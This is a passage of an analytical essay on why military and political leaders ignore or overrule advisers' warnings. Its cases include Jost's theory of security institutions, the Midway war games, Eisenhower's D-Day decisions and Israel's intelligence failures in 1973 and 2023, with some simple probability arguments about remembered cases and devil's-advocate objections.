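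### Why leaders weaken their own advisers

*Bureaucracies at War* (Jost, 2024) explains why a leader might frighten or exclude his advisers, even though doing so seems to harm his own interests. The institutions that inform a leader best also give officials the power to punish him. Officials who meet regularly and know the leader's plans can leak them, embarrass him or, in some countries, organise a coup. A leader who fears his officials more than he fears a mistake abroad may therefore prefer to be less well informed.

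The same problem occurs in democracies. President Lyndon Johnson believed that meetings of the National Security Council, which brought the main foreign policy officials together, would "leak out like a sieve", so he moved the important decisions on Vietnam to a small Tuesday lunch. The lunch did not leak, but it left out several officials who had deep doubts about escalating the war. Johnson escalated in 1965, and by 1968 the war had damaged him so much politically that he did not run for re-election.

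Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews Jost's theory and the evidence for it. Jost classifies national security institutions by how well the leader can search for information and how much access officials have to it:

| Type | How it works | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials advise the leader and talk to one another | Officials can check one another's claims |
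| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader, with little contact between agencies | One agency's errors can go unchallenged |
| Fragmented | The leader excludes officials from decisions | Officials have little reason to gather useful information |
| Dictatorial | Rare, so Jost analyses it little | |

Stalin's arrangements in 1941 look siloed. Golikov and Merkulov ran separate services that sent their reports upwards, and Stalin judged between them himself.

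Jost argues that officials in a fragmented system try to work out what the leader already believes. They look for information that supports it or, if they find none, write something so bland that no outcome can prove them wrong. According to Jost, this flattery makes the leader more confident without making him better informed, because people enjoy good news about themselves and do not discount it enough. In principle, a leader who knows that his officials flatter him could ignore their agreement and be no worse off than if he decided alone.

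Two crises under Mao Zedong illustrate the theory, because the same leader faced them with different institutions. In 1962 Mao had early intelligence that Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was planning to attack the mainland. Military officers and diplomats discussed it candidly with him. The diplomats suspected that the United States was not behind the plan, asked the Americans through their embassy in Warsaw, and received confirmation, personally approved by President Kennedy, that it was not. Mao mobilised troops publicly but did not use force. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the links between Mao and his foreign policy officials. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting the Soviet Union to back down, but it escalated and by the autumn was making veiled nuclear threats. Mao was also older by then and more anxious about his legacy, so the comparison does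 not isolate the effect of the institutions.

Jost therefore also looks for the pattern in data on the national security institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions achieved their goals in international crises more often than states with the other types, and the type of institution predicted success better than whether a country was a democracy. Mastro reports the direction of this difference but not its size, so her account can't be used to estimate how many failed crises better institutions might prevent. The institutions may also look more important than they are, because leaders choose them. A leader who fears a coup may exclude his officials and also have other problems that make him more likely to fail.

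Mastro finds the theory convincing but thinks it assumes too much about officials. Jost's case studies suggest that leaders could have avoided mistakes by using information the bureaucracy already had. She replies that this information is often incomplete, that agencies and individuals interpret it differently, and that war may involve too many variables to predict. It is also unclear which institutions work fastest in a crisis, or how much information is enough.

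Her other main objection is that a leader can receive accurate intelligence and still misread it. She cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give most weight to vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they are trained to measure, usually military strength. The finding fits Stalin rather well if Hitler's letters are genuine, since Stalin would have trusted a personal assurance over a count of divisions. Israel also missed warnings in 1973, although its officers had far less to fear from speaking up than Stalin's did.

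The colonel faces a small version of Jost's trade-off. Her software cannot leak her plans or plot against her, but the general can check its record, which gives her a reason to leave it switched off. Fear of her does not affect the software itself, but it may affect the people who supply its data. If her supply officer is afraid to admit that ammunition is short and enters a higher figure, the software will recommend attacks that the brigade cannot sustain.

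### Xi Jinping's military command

In the 2025 interview, Jost said he was reasonably convinced that Xi Jinping had inherited siloed institutions when he became China's leader in 2012. The Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces, was largely separate from the civilian ministries. Xi, who chairs the commission, has tightened his direct control without connecting it more closely to the civilian side, so the military can send him information that no other agency has checked. He also set up a National Security Commission, but Jost thinks it is largely an older group renamed and has concentrated on domestic matters.

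Jost thought Xi's dismissals of ministers and senior officers had probably made others more reluctant to speak. But most of the evidence came from junior officials, and he did not know whether Xi's direct advisers had the same fear.

The purge then reached the top of the commission. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 it announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the officer in charge of military discipline, were left of the seven members appointed in 2022.

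Officials attributed the January investigations to serious violations of discipline and law. The armed forces' newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives the chairman ultimate responsibility for the military. Both men had fought in the border conflicts with Vietnam, so Xi lost two of his few senior commanders with combat experience. The public record does not show whether either man had disagreed with him on a military question. Officers promoted in their place may also not know, which gives them reason to be careful about disagreeing with him at all.

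## Midway and Normandy: two commands that overruled a warning

In the Second World War, two commands heard warnings of heavy losses shortly before a major operation and went ahead anyway. The Japanese navy went ahead at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and lost four aircraft carriers. Two years later General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, sent two American airborne divisions into Normandy against the advice of his air commander, and losses were far lighter than the air commander had feared. Both results depended partly on luck and on things that neither command could have known, although they make the Japanese admirals look foolish and Eisenhower look wise.

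### The war games aboard *Yamato*

Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to capture Midway, a small American atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the US carriers when they came to defend it. In the first days of May 1942, his senior officers played through the plan in a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. In a war game, players give orders for each side and umpires decide the outcome when the forces meet. For an air attack, an umpire applies rules for the aircraft's effectiveness and rolls dice to determine how many bombs hit.

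Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, was the chief umpire, so he was judging a plan his own headquarters had produced. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that umpires are a game's dominant players and that people wrongly treat them as impartial controllers.

During the game, bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' planes were away raiding the island. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Okumiya Masatake, rolled the dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which left *Kaga* sunk and *Akagi* slightly damaged. *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the games, an invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji.

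This account comes from a postwar book by Okumiya and Fuchida Mitsuo, a pilot who also attended the game. No records of the game survive, and Fuchida was an unreliable witness who falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a series of posts on a naval war-gaming blog, suggests that the two men may have wanted to shift blame from Yamamoto and themselves to Ugaki.

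### Whether Ugaki was right to change the result

In *Shattered Sword*, their history of the battle, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the game "four days of scripted silliness". Others have defended Ugaki's ruling, including Rob Doane, a curator, who argues in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) that nine hits was a wildly improbable score. The attackers in the game were bombers flying level at high altitude, and such bombers rarely hit a fast ship that was free to turn. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the Japanese carriers, and all of them missed.

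Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, also thinks the umpires were justified. He describes a training game in which a small force crippled a much larger fleet because its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is about three in ten thousand. Running the game a thousand times would show staff that the result was a fluke, but if they play only once, they may base the rest of the game on it, so an umpire has good reason to step in.

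The defence is weaker if Ugaki corrected only the results that hurt his own side. Okumiya and Fuchida wrote that rulings on air combat also changed, always in Japan's favour. Suppose an attack is equally likely to score zero, three or six hits, an average of three. An umpire who cuts every six to three but never raises a zero lowers the average to two, which makes the plan look safer than it is even if he can defend each correction.

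Bringing *Kaga* back can also be defended. A comment on *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* credits the historian Alan Zimm with the argument that officers could not usefully rehearse the later invasions without the carriers those invasions needed. But the rehearsal then assumed that Japan would take Midway without losing a carrier. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, says umpires who change a result should record the original result and why they changed it, so that the staff can still learn from it.

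### The question about an ambush

A question asked at the games was a more useful warning than the dice. Yamamoto's planners assumed that the American carriers would stay at Pearl Harbor until the attack on Midway began, and would then need three days to arrive. Someone asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank while the Japanese planes were attacking the island. Hanson writes that Yamamoto himself asked it.

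Genda Minoru, the air officer of the carrier force, replied with a slogan, "one touch of an armoured sleeve", meaning that the Japanese would brush the Americans aside. Ugaki warned that the danger needed more thought. Yamamoto told Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his bombers armed with torpedoes in case enemy ships appeared. But the planners did not extend their air searches to the area where an ambush was likely. Rubel explains that the plan depended on surprise, and admitting the Americans might be waiting would have meant starting the plan again with no time left.

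Peter Perla makes the same criticism in *The Art of Wargaming*, in a passage that Galarneau (1991) quotes in *Japanese Midway Wargame*. He thinks changing a few dice rolls did little harm and that the real failure was ignoring the questions the game had raised.

The staff had another chance on 25 May, when they played a second set of games. This time the American carriers came out to fight. Japan sank both of them but lost one carrier and had two more damaged, and there is no sign that anyone altered the result. The games also exposed a gap in the planned air searches, according to *Countdown to Midway*. By then, losses in the Battle of the Coral Sea had reduced the force from the planned six carriers to four. The fleet began sailing on 27 May with the plan largely unchanged.

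On 4 June the American carriers were already waiting north-east of Midway. Their dive-bombers wrecked three of Nagumo's carriers that morning and the fourth later in the day. Hanson says Nagumo's force had not followed Yamamoto's order to hold bombers ready.

Some accounts claim that the games predicted all this. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* says that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the US commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, later did, and that an umpire ruled it "impossible". *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* traces the story to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, who told it second-hand without naming his source. Okumiya and Fuchida do not mention the story, although it would have strengthened their case against Ugaki.

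The disputed dice roll did not predict the battle either, since it concerned level bombers from the island, and the planes that destroyed the carriers were mostly dive-bombers from ships. The Americans were able to set the real ambush because their codebreakers had worked out where and when the Japanese would attack. Yamamoto could not have learned that from any game, but his staff could search for the Americans without knowing how they might have got there.

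Only eight months earlier, the same navy had responded well to an unwelcome result. In a September 1941 war game of the attack on Pearl Harbor, American patrols detected the Japanese force, disrupted the attack and sank two carriers. The staff then changed the route so that the carriers approached from the north and made the last run at night. Nagumo had opposed the Pearl Harbor attack, and its success left him in a poor position to object to the Midway plan. He doubted that plan too, but said privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward.

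### Eisenhower's two decisions in June 1944

Eisenhower followed one adviser and overruled another within about a week. He had set the invasion of Normandy for 5 June, but on the evening of 3 June his chief meteorologist, Group Captain James Stagg, forecast storms in the Channel, with cloud so low that aircraft could not support the landings. The commanders questioned Stagg closely, and early the next morning Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day. Stagg then predicted a short break in the weather on 6 June, and Eisenhower decided to invade that day.

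Waiting longer would have been a serious setback, because the landings needed particular tides and the night drop needed moonlight. The next suitable tides were about two weeks away, and when they came, a severe storm struck the Channel. Eisenhower could not have known about that storm, so it isn't evidence that he decided well.

The second warning came from Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied air forces assigned to the invasion. At the end of May he urged Eisenhower to cancel the American airborne landings. According to The History Reader's *Eisenhower and the Road to D-Day*, some estimates were that German guns would shoot down half the planes carrying American paratroopers and 70 percent of the gliders. The Pritzker Military Museum & Library's *Secret Cable from General Eisenhower to General Marshall Reporting on Airborne Success* instead gives the first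 figure as casualties among nearly half the airborne troops.

In his memoir *Crusade in Europe* (1948), Eisenhower says that he told Leigh-Mallory to put the objection in a letter, so that Leigh-Mallory would be protected if he turned out to be right. The seaborne troops landing at Utah Beach would have to cross flooded ground on a few narrow causeways, and the paratroopers were to secure the inland ends. Eisenhower thought it over alone and concluded that cancelling the drop would mean giving up Utah, which would endanger the whole invasion. He telephoned Leigh-Mallory to say that the drop would go ahead and confirmed it in writing.

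Before the landings, Eisenhower also drafted a statement to issue if they failed. It praised the troops and ended, "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone."

The losses were much lower than the forecasts:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Half of the planes carrying American paratroopers | About 30 of 1,250 aircraft, or 2.4 percent, in Eisenhower's first report |
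| American airborne troops | Nearly half | About 2,500 killed, wounded or missing on the first day, roughly one in six |
| Gliders | 70 percent | Heavy, but below the prediction |

Eisenhower sent the aircraft figure to Washington on the morning of 6 June, before a full count was possible. Aircraft losses also do not reflect everything that went wrong with the drop. Pilots veered off course in thick cloud and scattered paratroopers across the peninsula, some of whom drowned in flooded fields or in the Channel. But the poor weather also helped the Allies because the Germans did not expect a landing in it, according to a reference work from ABC-CLIO.

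Leigh-Mallory's fear about gliders had some basis. The Liberation Trilogy's *The Most Glorious Episode in Our History* explains that planners had already reduced the gliders' role because landing them at night among Normandy's small hedged fields was so dangerous. This exposed fewer men to the danger he described.

### Judging the procedure apart from the result

A warning usually combines a prediction with a recommendation. Leigh-Mallory predicted enormous losses and recommended cancelling the drop. Eisenhower could take the prediction seriously and still reject the recommendation, because he had weighed the consequences of being wrong either way and thought cancelling would put even more at risk.

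Yamamoto's staff made no such comparison. Nobody was asking them to cancel the operation, and wider searches would have taken only a few aircraft and some fuel. Stalin had faced a similar choice in June 1941, when the burden of taking precautions was small compared with the disaster they might have limited. An adviser who asks for a precaution needs much weaker evidence than one who asks the commander to abandon the plan.

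The two commands also treated the objectors differently. Leigh-Mallory objected in writing and got a prompt answer, and his superior accepted the blame in advance. The officers aboard *Yamato* got a slogan from Genda and a spoken order from Yamamoto that the carrier force did not follow. But Eisenhower, by his own account, consulted nobody else about the letter, so he had no independent check on Leigh-Mallory's figures.

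Both commands would have different reputations if the results had been reversed. If German gunners had shot down half the transport planes, historians would remember Leigh-Mallory as the expert Eisenhower should have listened to, even though Eisenhower would have followed the same procedure. If the American carriers had reached Midway two days late, Japan might have captured the island with the same inadequate searches, and Genda's slogan would look like well-founded confidence.

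### Why famous failures mislead

The historian Matthew Caffrey writes that Midway is arguably the most often told incident in the history of war gaming. People tell it because Japan lost. When a commander overrules a warning and nothing goes wrong, usually nobody holds an inquiry or writes a book about it, so the cases people remember are not a fair sample of the cases that occurred.

Suppose commanders overrule 100 warnings, and 10 of those decisions end in disaster. Historians write about nine of the disasters but only three of the other 90 decisions. A reader who studies all 12 published cases will find that overruling the adviser led to disaster 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

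In general, let *p* be the share of overruled warnings that end in disaster, *a* the chance that people remember a disaster, and *b* the chance that they remember a case without one. Then

odds of disaster among remembered cases = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*.

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9. People are 27 times as likely to remember a disaster, so the odds in the published cases are 3 to 1. Anyone who knew *a*/*b* could calculate the true rate from the published cases, but nobody knows that ratio. The accident files that the NTSB studied have the same weakness, because they leave out the flights on which a first officer's challenge worked.

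Dramatic success can also distort how people remember a decision to overrule a warning. Yamamoto overruled Nagumo's doubts about Pearl Harbor, and people tend to remember that as boldness. The Japanese navy seems to have let that one success discredit officers whose doubts about Midway deserved a hearing.

A warning is even harder to judge when the commander heeds it. If Eisenhower had cancelled the drop, nobody would have learned how many planes the Germans would have shot down, and historians might have credited Leigh-Mallory's forecast with saving two divisions.

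A better estimate would start with a complete list of warnings, drawn up before anyone knew the results. The colonel's software log could serve as one if it included even the trivial recommendations she rejects, and anyone calculating how much her overrides help or hurt would need it. Famous cases can still show how a warning got lost, as Genda's answer does, but they cannot show how often overruling an adviser is wrong.

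### Eliot Cohen's case for overruling generals

In *Supreme Command* (2002), the American strategist Eliot Cohen argues that political leaders should question their generals constantly and overrule them when necessary. He opposes what he calls the "normal theory" of civil-military relations, which he associates with his teacher Samuel Huntington. *Fighting Men*, a review of the book in The National Interest, summarises that theory as keeping soldiers out of politics and giving them as free a hand as possible in military matters.

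Cohen studies four leaders who repeatedly broke this rule and won: Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. Ben-Gurion, for example, made his commanders switch from insurgent to conventional warfare while they were still fighting. According to a summary from the Royal Australian Air Force, all four mastered the details of war, which allowed them to ask officers difficult questions.

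Cohen calls the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides argue openly but the politician has the final say. A Hoover Institution essay describes this as a way to expose assumptions and debate strategy, and notes that the four leaders often exasperated their generals. Cohen's argument therefore depends on generals willing to argue back. Churchill told a senior officer who apologised for disagreeing forcibly with him that in war "you only have to be right".

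Some critics draw the opposite lesson from Vietnam because they think the United States lost the war through civilian interference. Cohen replies that rigid military professionalism contributed to the defeat, and that better dialogue might have prevented a failure on that scale. The Texas National Security Review's *Is the Pentagon at War Against America's Presidents?* reviews a book by Mark Perry, who assumes that military leadership should sometimes prevail over a president's judgment in wartime. It objects that he does not work out where to draw the line between civilian and military decisions.

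The main objection to Cohen is his choice of cases. The National Interest notes that he covers only Western democratic leaders since 1861. All four were also successful, so the book has the selection problem in reverse. Hitler also questioned and overruled his generals. A study that included him and other leaders who lost might find that intervention makes victory more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect.

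Cohen could answer that Hitler gave orders to frightened men rather than holding a real dialogue with them. This distinction is fair, but it can make the theory impossible to disprove if every failed intervention is judged not to have been a proper dialogue. The Iraq war shows the difficulty. President George W. Bush read *Supreme Command* about six months before the 2003 invasion, according to a History News Network article by the historian Peter Mansoor, and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, pressed for the small, fast attacking force he preferred. Mansoor still calls the war a failure of presidential leadership. To test Cohen's claim, a researcher would have to judge the quality of the dialogue without knowing who won.

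Even if Cohen is right, his argument gives the colonel little support. The leaders he describes earned their confidence by questioning their advisers about the reasons for a plan and changing their minds when the answers were good, whereas the colonel asks the software nothing and never changes her mind because of it.

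## Israel in 1973 and 2023: an army with official dissenters

Israel has twice suffered a surprise attack after its intelligence services had collected evidence that one was coming. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, attacked on 7 October 2023. Between the two attacks, the army's intelligence directorate, Aman, set up a small office to serve as an official dissenter, with the assigned job of arguing against the directorate's prevailing assessment. Unlike Stalin's officers, its staff did not risk execution for contradicting a superior, and they could write directly to the country's leaders. They reportedly did so in September 2023, but the leaders did not change their minds.

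### The assumption about Egypt

Before the 1973 war, Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis call these two beliefs "the conception". Egypt lacked that air power, so Aman concluded that war was unlikely. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry led by the head of Israel's Supreme Court, found that the conception was obsolete by the time war came. Egypt had settled for the smaller aim of seizing a strip of land across the Suez Canal under cover of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

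The director of Aman, Eliyahu Zeira, had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so the General Staff built its defence plans on this promise. It had no detailed plan for the regular forces alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

By early October there was plenty of evidence against the conception. Egypt and Syria had massed more troops along the front lines than ever before. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a secret meeting in September at which King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source for Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, warned of war on 1 October and again on the night before it began. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs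 from Arganot Commission* reports that Aman learned on the afternoon of 5 October that Soviet diplomats and their families were leaving Syria. Aman still rated the probability of war as low, and even "lower than low".

Some evidence never reached Aman's headquarters. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, which faced Egypt, concluded that the Egyptian "exercise" was a cover for war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* says he gave documents on Egypt's preparations to his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, on 1 and 3 October. Gedalia did not pass them on. They might not have changed Zeira's mind, since he was already explaining away stronger evidence, but nobody at headquarters had the chance to consider them.

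### The false alarm of May 1973

Egypt had massed troops along the canal in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. In May the Israeli army prepared for war although Zeira thought war was unlikely, and he was right. That made his judgment harder to challenge in October. He testified that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time treats it as a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

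Three drills in a row are weak evidence that the next build-up is also a drill. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate for small samples, puts the chance of an event at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it has happened *k* times in *n* cases. After three build-ups and no wars, the rule gives a 1/5 chance that the fourth means war. This estimate is crude because it ignores everything else Aman knew, but most of Aman's other information that week pointed towards war. At a 1/5 chance, an alert is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the damage it would prevent in a war.

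The commission reached a similar conclusion without giving a number. It said the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of that week and, by the morning of 5 October, an extensive one even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

### What the Agranat Commission found

At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira reported that the war would start at 6 p.m. It started at about 2 p.m., while the reserves were still mobilising. The commission placed the main responsibility on Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev, and said neither could stay in his post. It also recommended ending Elazar's appointment as chief of staff. It did not blame the defence minister, because he had no duty to order precautions beyond those his generals recommended, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation that morning.

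The minister was not getting good advice, or even more than one opinion, though the standard the commission applied to him assumed that he was. The commission found that Aman was the only body in Israel that assessed intelligence, so the army and the cabinet both heard the same view. It described Zeira as very self-confident and ready to act as "final arbiter" in intelligence matters. His authority over the assessment was close to unchecked, although he did not have the final say on whether to mobilise.

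### The review office

After the war, Israel gave other bodies the job of assessing intelligence too. The Mossad, the foreign ministry and the domestic security service, the Shin Bet, set up analysis departments, and the army's regional commands began producing assessments to compete with Aman's. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, but the post never lasted. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, explains that the agencies opposed the idea and prime ministers did not want anyone between them and the agencies.

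Aman's review office had the job of disagreeing. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". Its other name, the Devil's Advocate, comes from a Catholic post that Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. Marchio also describes a little-known attempt by American intelligence to start a similar programme after the 1973 war. A red team, a related idea from the Cold War, is a group that takes the enemy's side and works out what it would do. *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article in the Israeli army's journal, criticises the Hebrew term for intelligence review for making people think of contrarians who are wise after the event.

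According to Kuperwasser, the office employs experienced officers who are known for original thinking and whom the analysts respect. These officers write papers arguing against the analysts' conclusions, and they examine disasters that nobody else considers likely. Their papers go directly to the director of Aman and all the major decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise cannot hold the papers back, as Gedalia did with Siman-Tov's documents. Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department, and Kuperwasser says senior officers do not criticise those who do.

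Kuperwasser had run Aman's research division until 2006, so he was describing criticism of his own department and had some reason to present it favourably. He admits that analysts seldom write the memos, and suggests that the official assessment may already include their opinions. They may also have doubted that a memo would achieve anything. He says the office can write anything to anyone, but mentions no power to demand a reply, change an assessment or order an alert.

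### The warnings before 7 October 2023

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a new conception. They believed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and improve its economy, and that it lacked the will and the ability to launch a large attack. Hanauer and Connell (2024) write in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that Israel moved intelligence resources away from Gaza to threats it considered more serious, such as Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah.

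Before the October 2023 attack, Israel had Hamas's plan for a mass ground invasion, which Israel code-named "Jericho Wall". Aman's communications-interception unit, Unit 8200, found the plan, and Aman turned it into a report in 2022. Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, ordered preparations based on it that July, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, but nobody carried them out. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, who headed the division when Hamas attacked, was never briefed on the plan. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks into the war, although he had previously run both Aman and the Southern Command.

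In July 2023 a woman in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise looked like the plan. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes her as writing that the plan was designed to start a war and was "not just a raid on a village". A lieutenant colonel answered warnings from a sergeant in the unit, known publicly as V, with "It sounds imaginary to me." In late September or early October, V emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers that Hamas had forces trained to carry out the plan.

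Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, also warned their superiors that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Many of them were killed in it. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women. That is plausible, but rank alone can produce the same result, since Siman-Tov was a man and his superior still withheld his documents.

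The review office had no such trouble reaching senior leaders. Its head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent two papers in September to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government, and made the same argument in two army discussions. Channel 12 relied at least partly on a letter he wrote that December, when he had an interest in showing he had been right. But the September papers went to many people, so an inquiry could easily check them.

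On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed Hamas fighters activating Israeli SIM cards. They had done this before, and it had always been a drill. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) says officers assumed the same again, although this time the fighters activated far more cards over a wider area. Finkelman, who headed the Southern Command by the time of the attack, had said in 2022 that Hamas could surprise Israel by disguising an attack as a drill, or if Israel mistook its preparations for defensive ones. Zitun cites a report that Finkelman made both mistakes in a phone call at 3 a.m. on 7 October. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* says intelligence officers also decided not to tell the troops on the border, because a visible reaction might have revealed to Hamas how Israel was watching it.

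| Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hamas's attack plan, 2022 | Intelligence officers and the head of the Operations Division | Ordered preparations that did not happen; the chief of staff, defence minister and prime minister never saw the plan |
| Sergeant V's emails | Senior intelligence officers, including the Gaza Division's | Dismissed the danger |
| The border observers' reports | Their superiors | Ignored them |
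| The review office's papers | Senior army and government leaders | Kept the existing assessment |
| Signs on the last night | The Shin Bet, the Southern Command and some senior officers | Suspected a drill and did not alert the troops on the border |

The people with the most specific evidence could not reach the leaders, and the review office, which could, sent them an argument that seems to have been more general. A minister who read that Hamas might soon start a confrontation could have assumed this meant rocket fire, which Israel had dealt with many times. That would have been harder to assume if the paper had included the invasion plan and V's account of the training. Channel 12's report does not establish whether the review office had seen either.

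Hamas had also planned to attack in the autumn of 2022 and at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times. Anyone who predicted war on those dates would have seemed wrong, like the agents who gave Stalin dates that Hitler later changed.

### What the inquiries found

One of the army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, concluded that nobody had seen any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This seems to conflict with V's emails and with the inquiries' own count of at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. The conclusion may be true if it means only that nobody knew the date.

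A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) reports that the panel concluded Israel had information that "could and should have led to an alert". The panel listed the army's failure to engage with Jericho Wall as one of six main causes of the disaster. It also found that the earlier inquiries had not examined how the army handled the plan, according to Ynetnews' *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*. The new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers from the reserves and reprimanded others.

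Zamir asked another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate Jericho Wall. In July 2026 Numa said that Hamas's plans had been at Israel's doorstep for nearly a decade and that his team was "beginning to understand" why the army had misread them. His mandate covers only the military, so he cannot say what ministers did with the review office's papers.

An independent state commission could, but Israel does not have one. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister at the time of the attack, opposed it and proposed a commission chosen by politicians. After an election in October 2026, a bill to create a state commission passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50 on 25 November (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026). It must pass three more votes. After the 1973 attack, the Agranat Commission published its interim report within six months.

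### Whether the sensors made human warnings easier to dismiss

Israel had built a barrier above and below ground along the Gaza border, with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. The army found that confidence in the barrier had led it to station fewer troops there. Its Southern Command expected, at worst, about 70 attackers to cross at two places, but about 5,000 crossed. The army also found that it had relied too much on technological surveillance (Center for Israel Education, 2025). Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had also neglected older habits, such as having every soldier at an outpost awake and ready at first light.

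This is good evidence that the technology left Israel with too few soldiers to stop an attack, but weaker evidence that officers dismissed human warnings because they trusted the technology. An officer who believed that no more than 70 men could get through the fence had some reason to think V's scenario was imaginary, but the published findings do not show that anyone rejected a warning for that reason. The belief that Hamas did not want a war would have been enough to make officers reject the warning. Officers in 1973 ignored similar warnings without such a fence.

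The border observers also complicate the claim, because they were part of the surveillance system. They used the army's cameras to watch Hamas train, and the failure came when their superiors discounted their interpretation of what they saw. Automated sensors can detect someone near the fence, but recognizing that weeks of exercises matched an invasion plan took people who knew the plan or the area.

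Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Numa was shocked that some people in the intelligence units had thought speech-to-text software could replace soldiers who understood Arabic and the speakers' culture. An accurate transcript can still leave out the tone or allusion that made a conversation alarming. Replacing these soldiers would have left the army with fewer people able to give a warning, which may be a bigger problem than officers trusting machines over the people who remained.

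### Assigned and sincere dissent

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* argues that Israel had no effective way of questioning its assumptions, even with the review office. This may be partly because people respond differently to someone whose job is to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The assigned role was less effective even when the group knew that the advocate really held the opinion. It also tended to make people think of new reasons for what they already believed.

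The management researcher Charles Schwenk reviewed other experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. So an official dissenter is probably better than no dissenter, though worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. But all of this evidence comes from short tasks with little at stake, and the review office's staff are career officers who may believe what they write.

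There is also a good reason to discount an official dissenter, which is that an objection carries little information if the office objects to nearly everything. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the assessment is wrong after an objection = odds before × (chance of an objection if it is wrong ÷ chance of an objection if it is right).

Suppose Aman's assessments are wrong one time in ten. If the review office objects to 95 percent of wrong assessments and 80 percent of right ones, its objection raises the chance of an error from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. If an analyst like V objects to 40 percent of wrong assessments but only 2 percent of right ones, her objection raises that chance to about 69 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a busy leader could reasonably ignore the office's objections but would be wrong to ignore V's.

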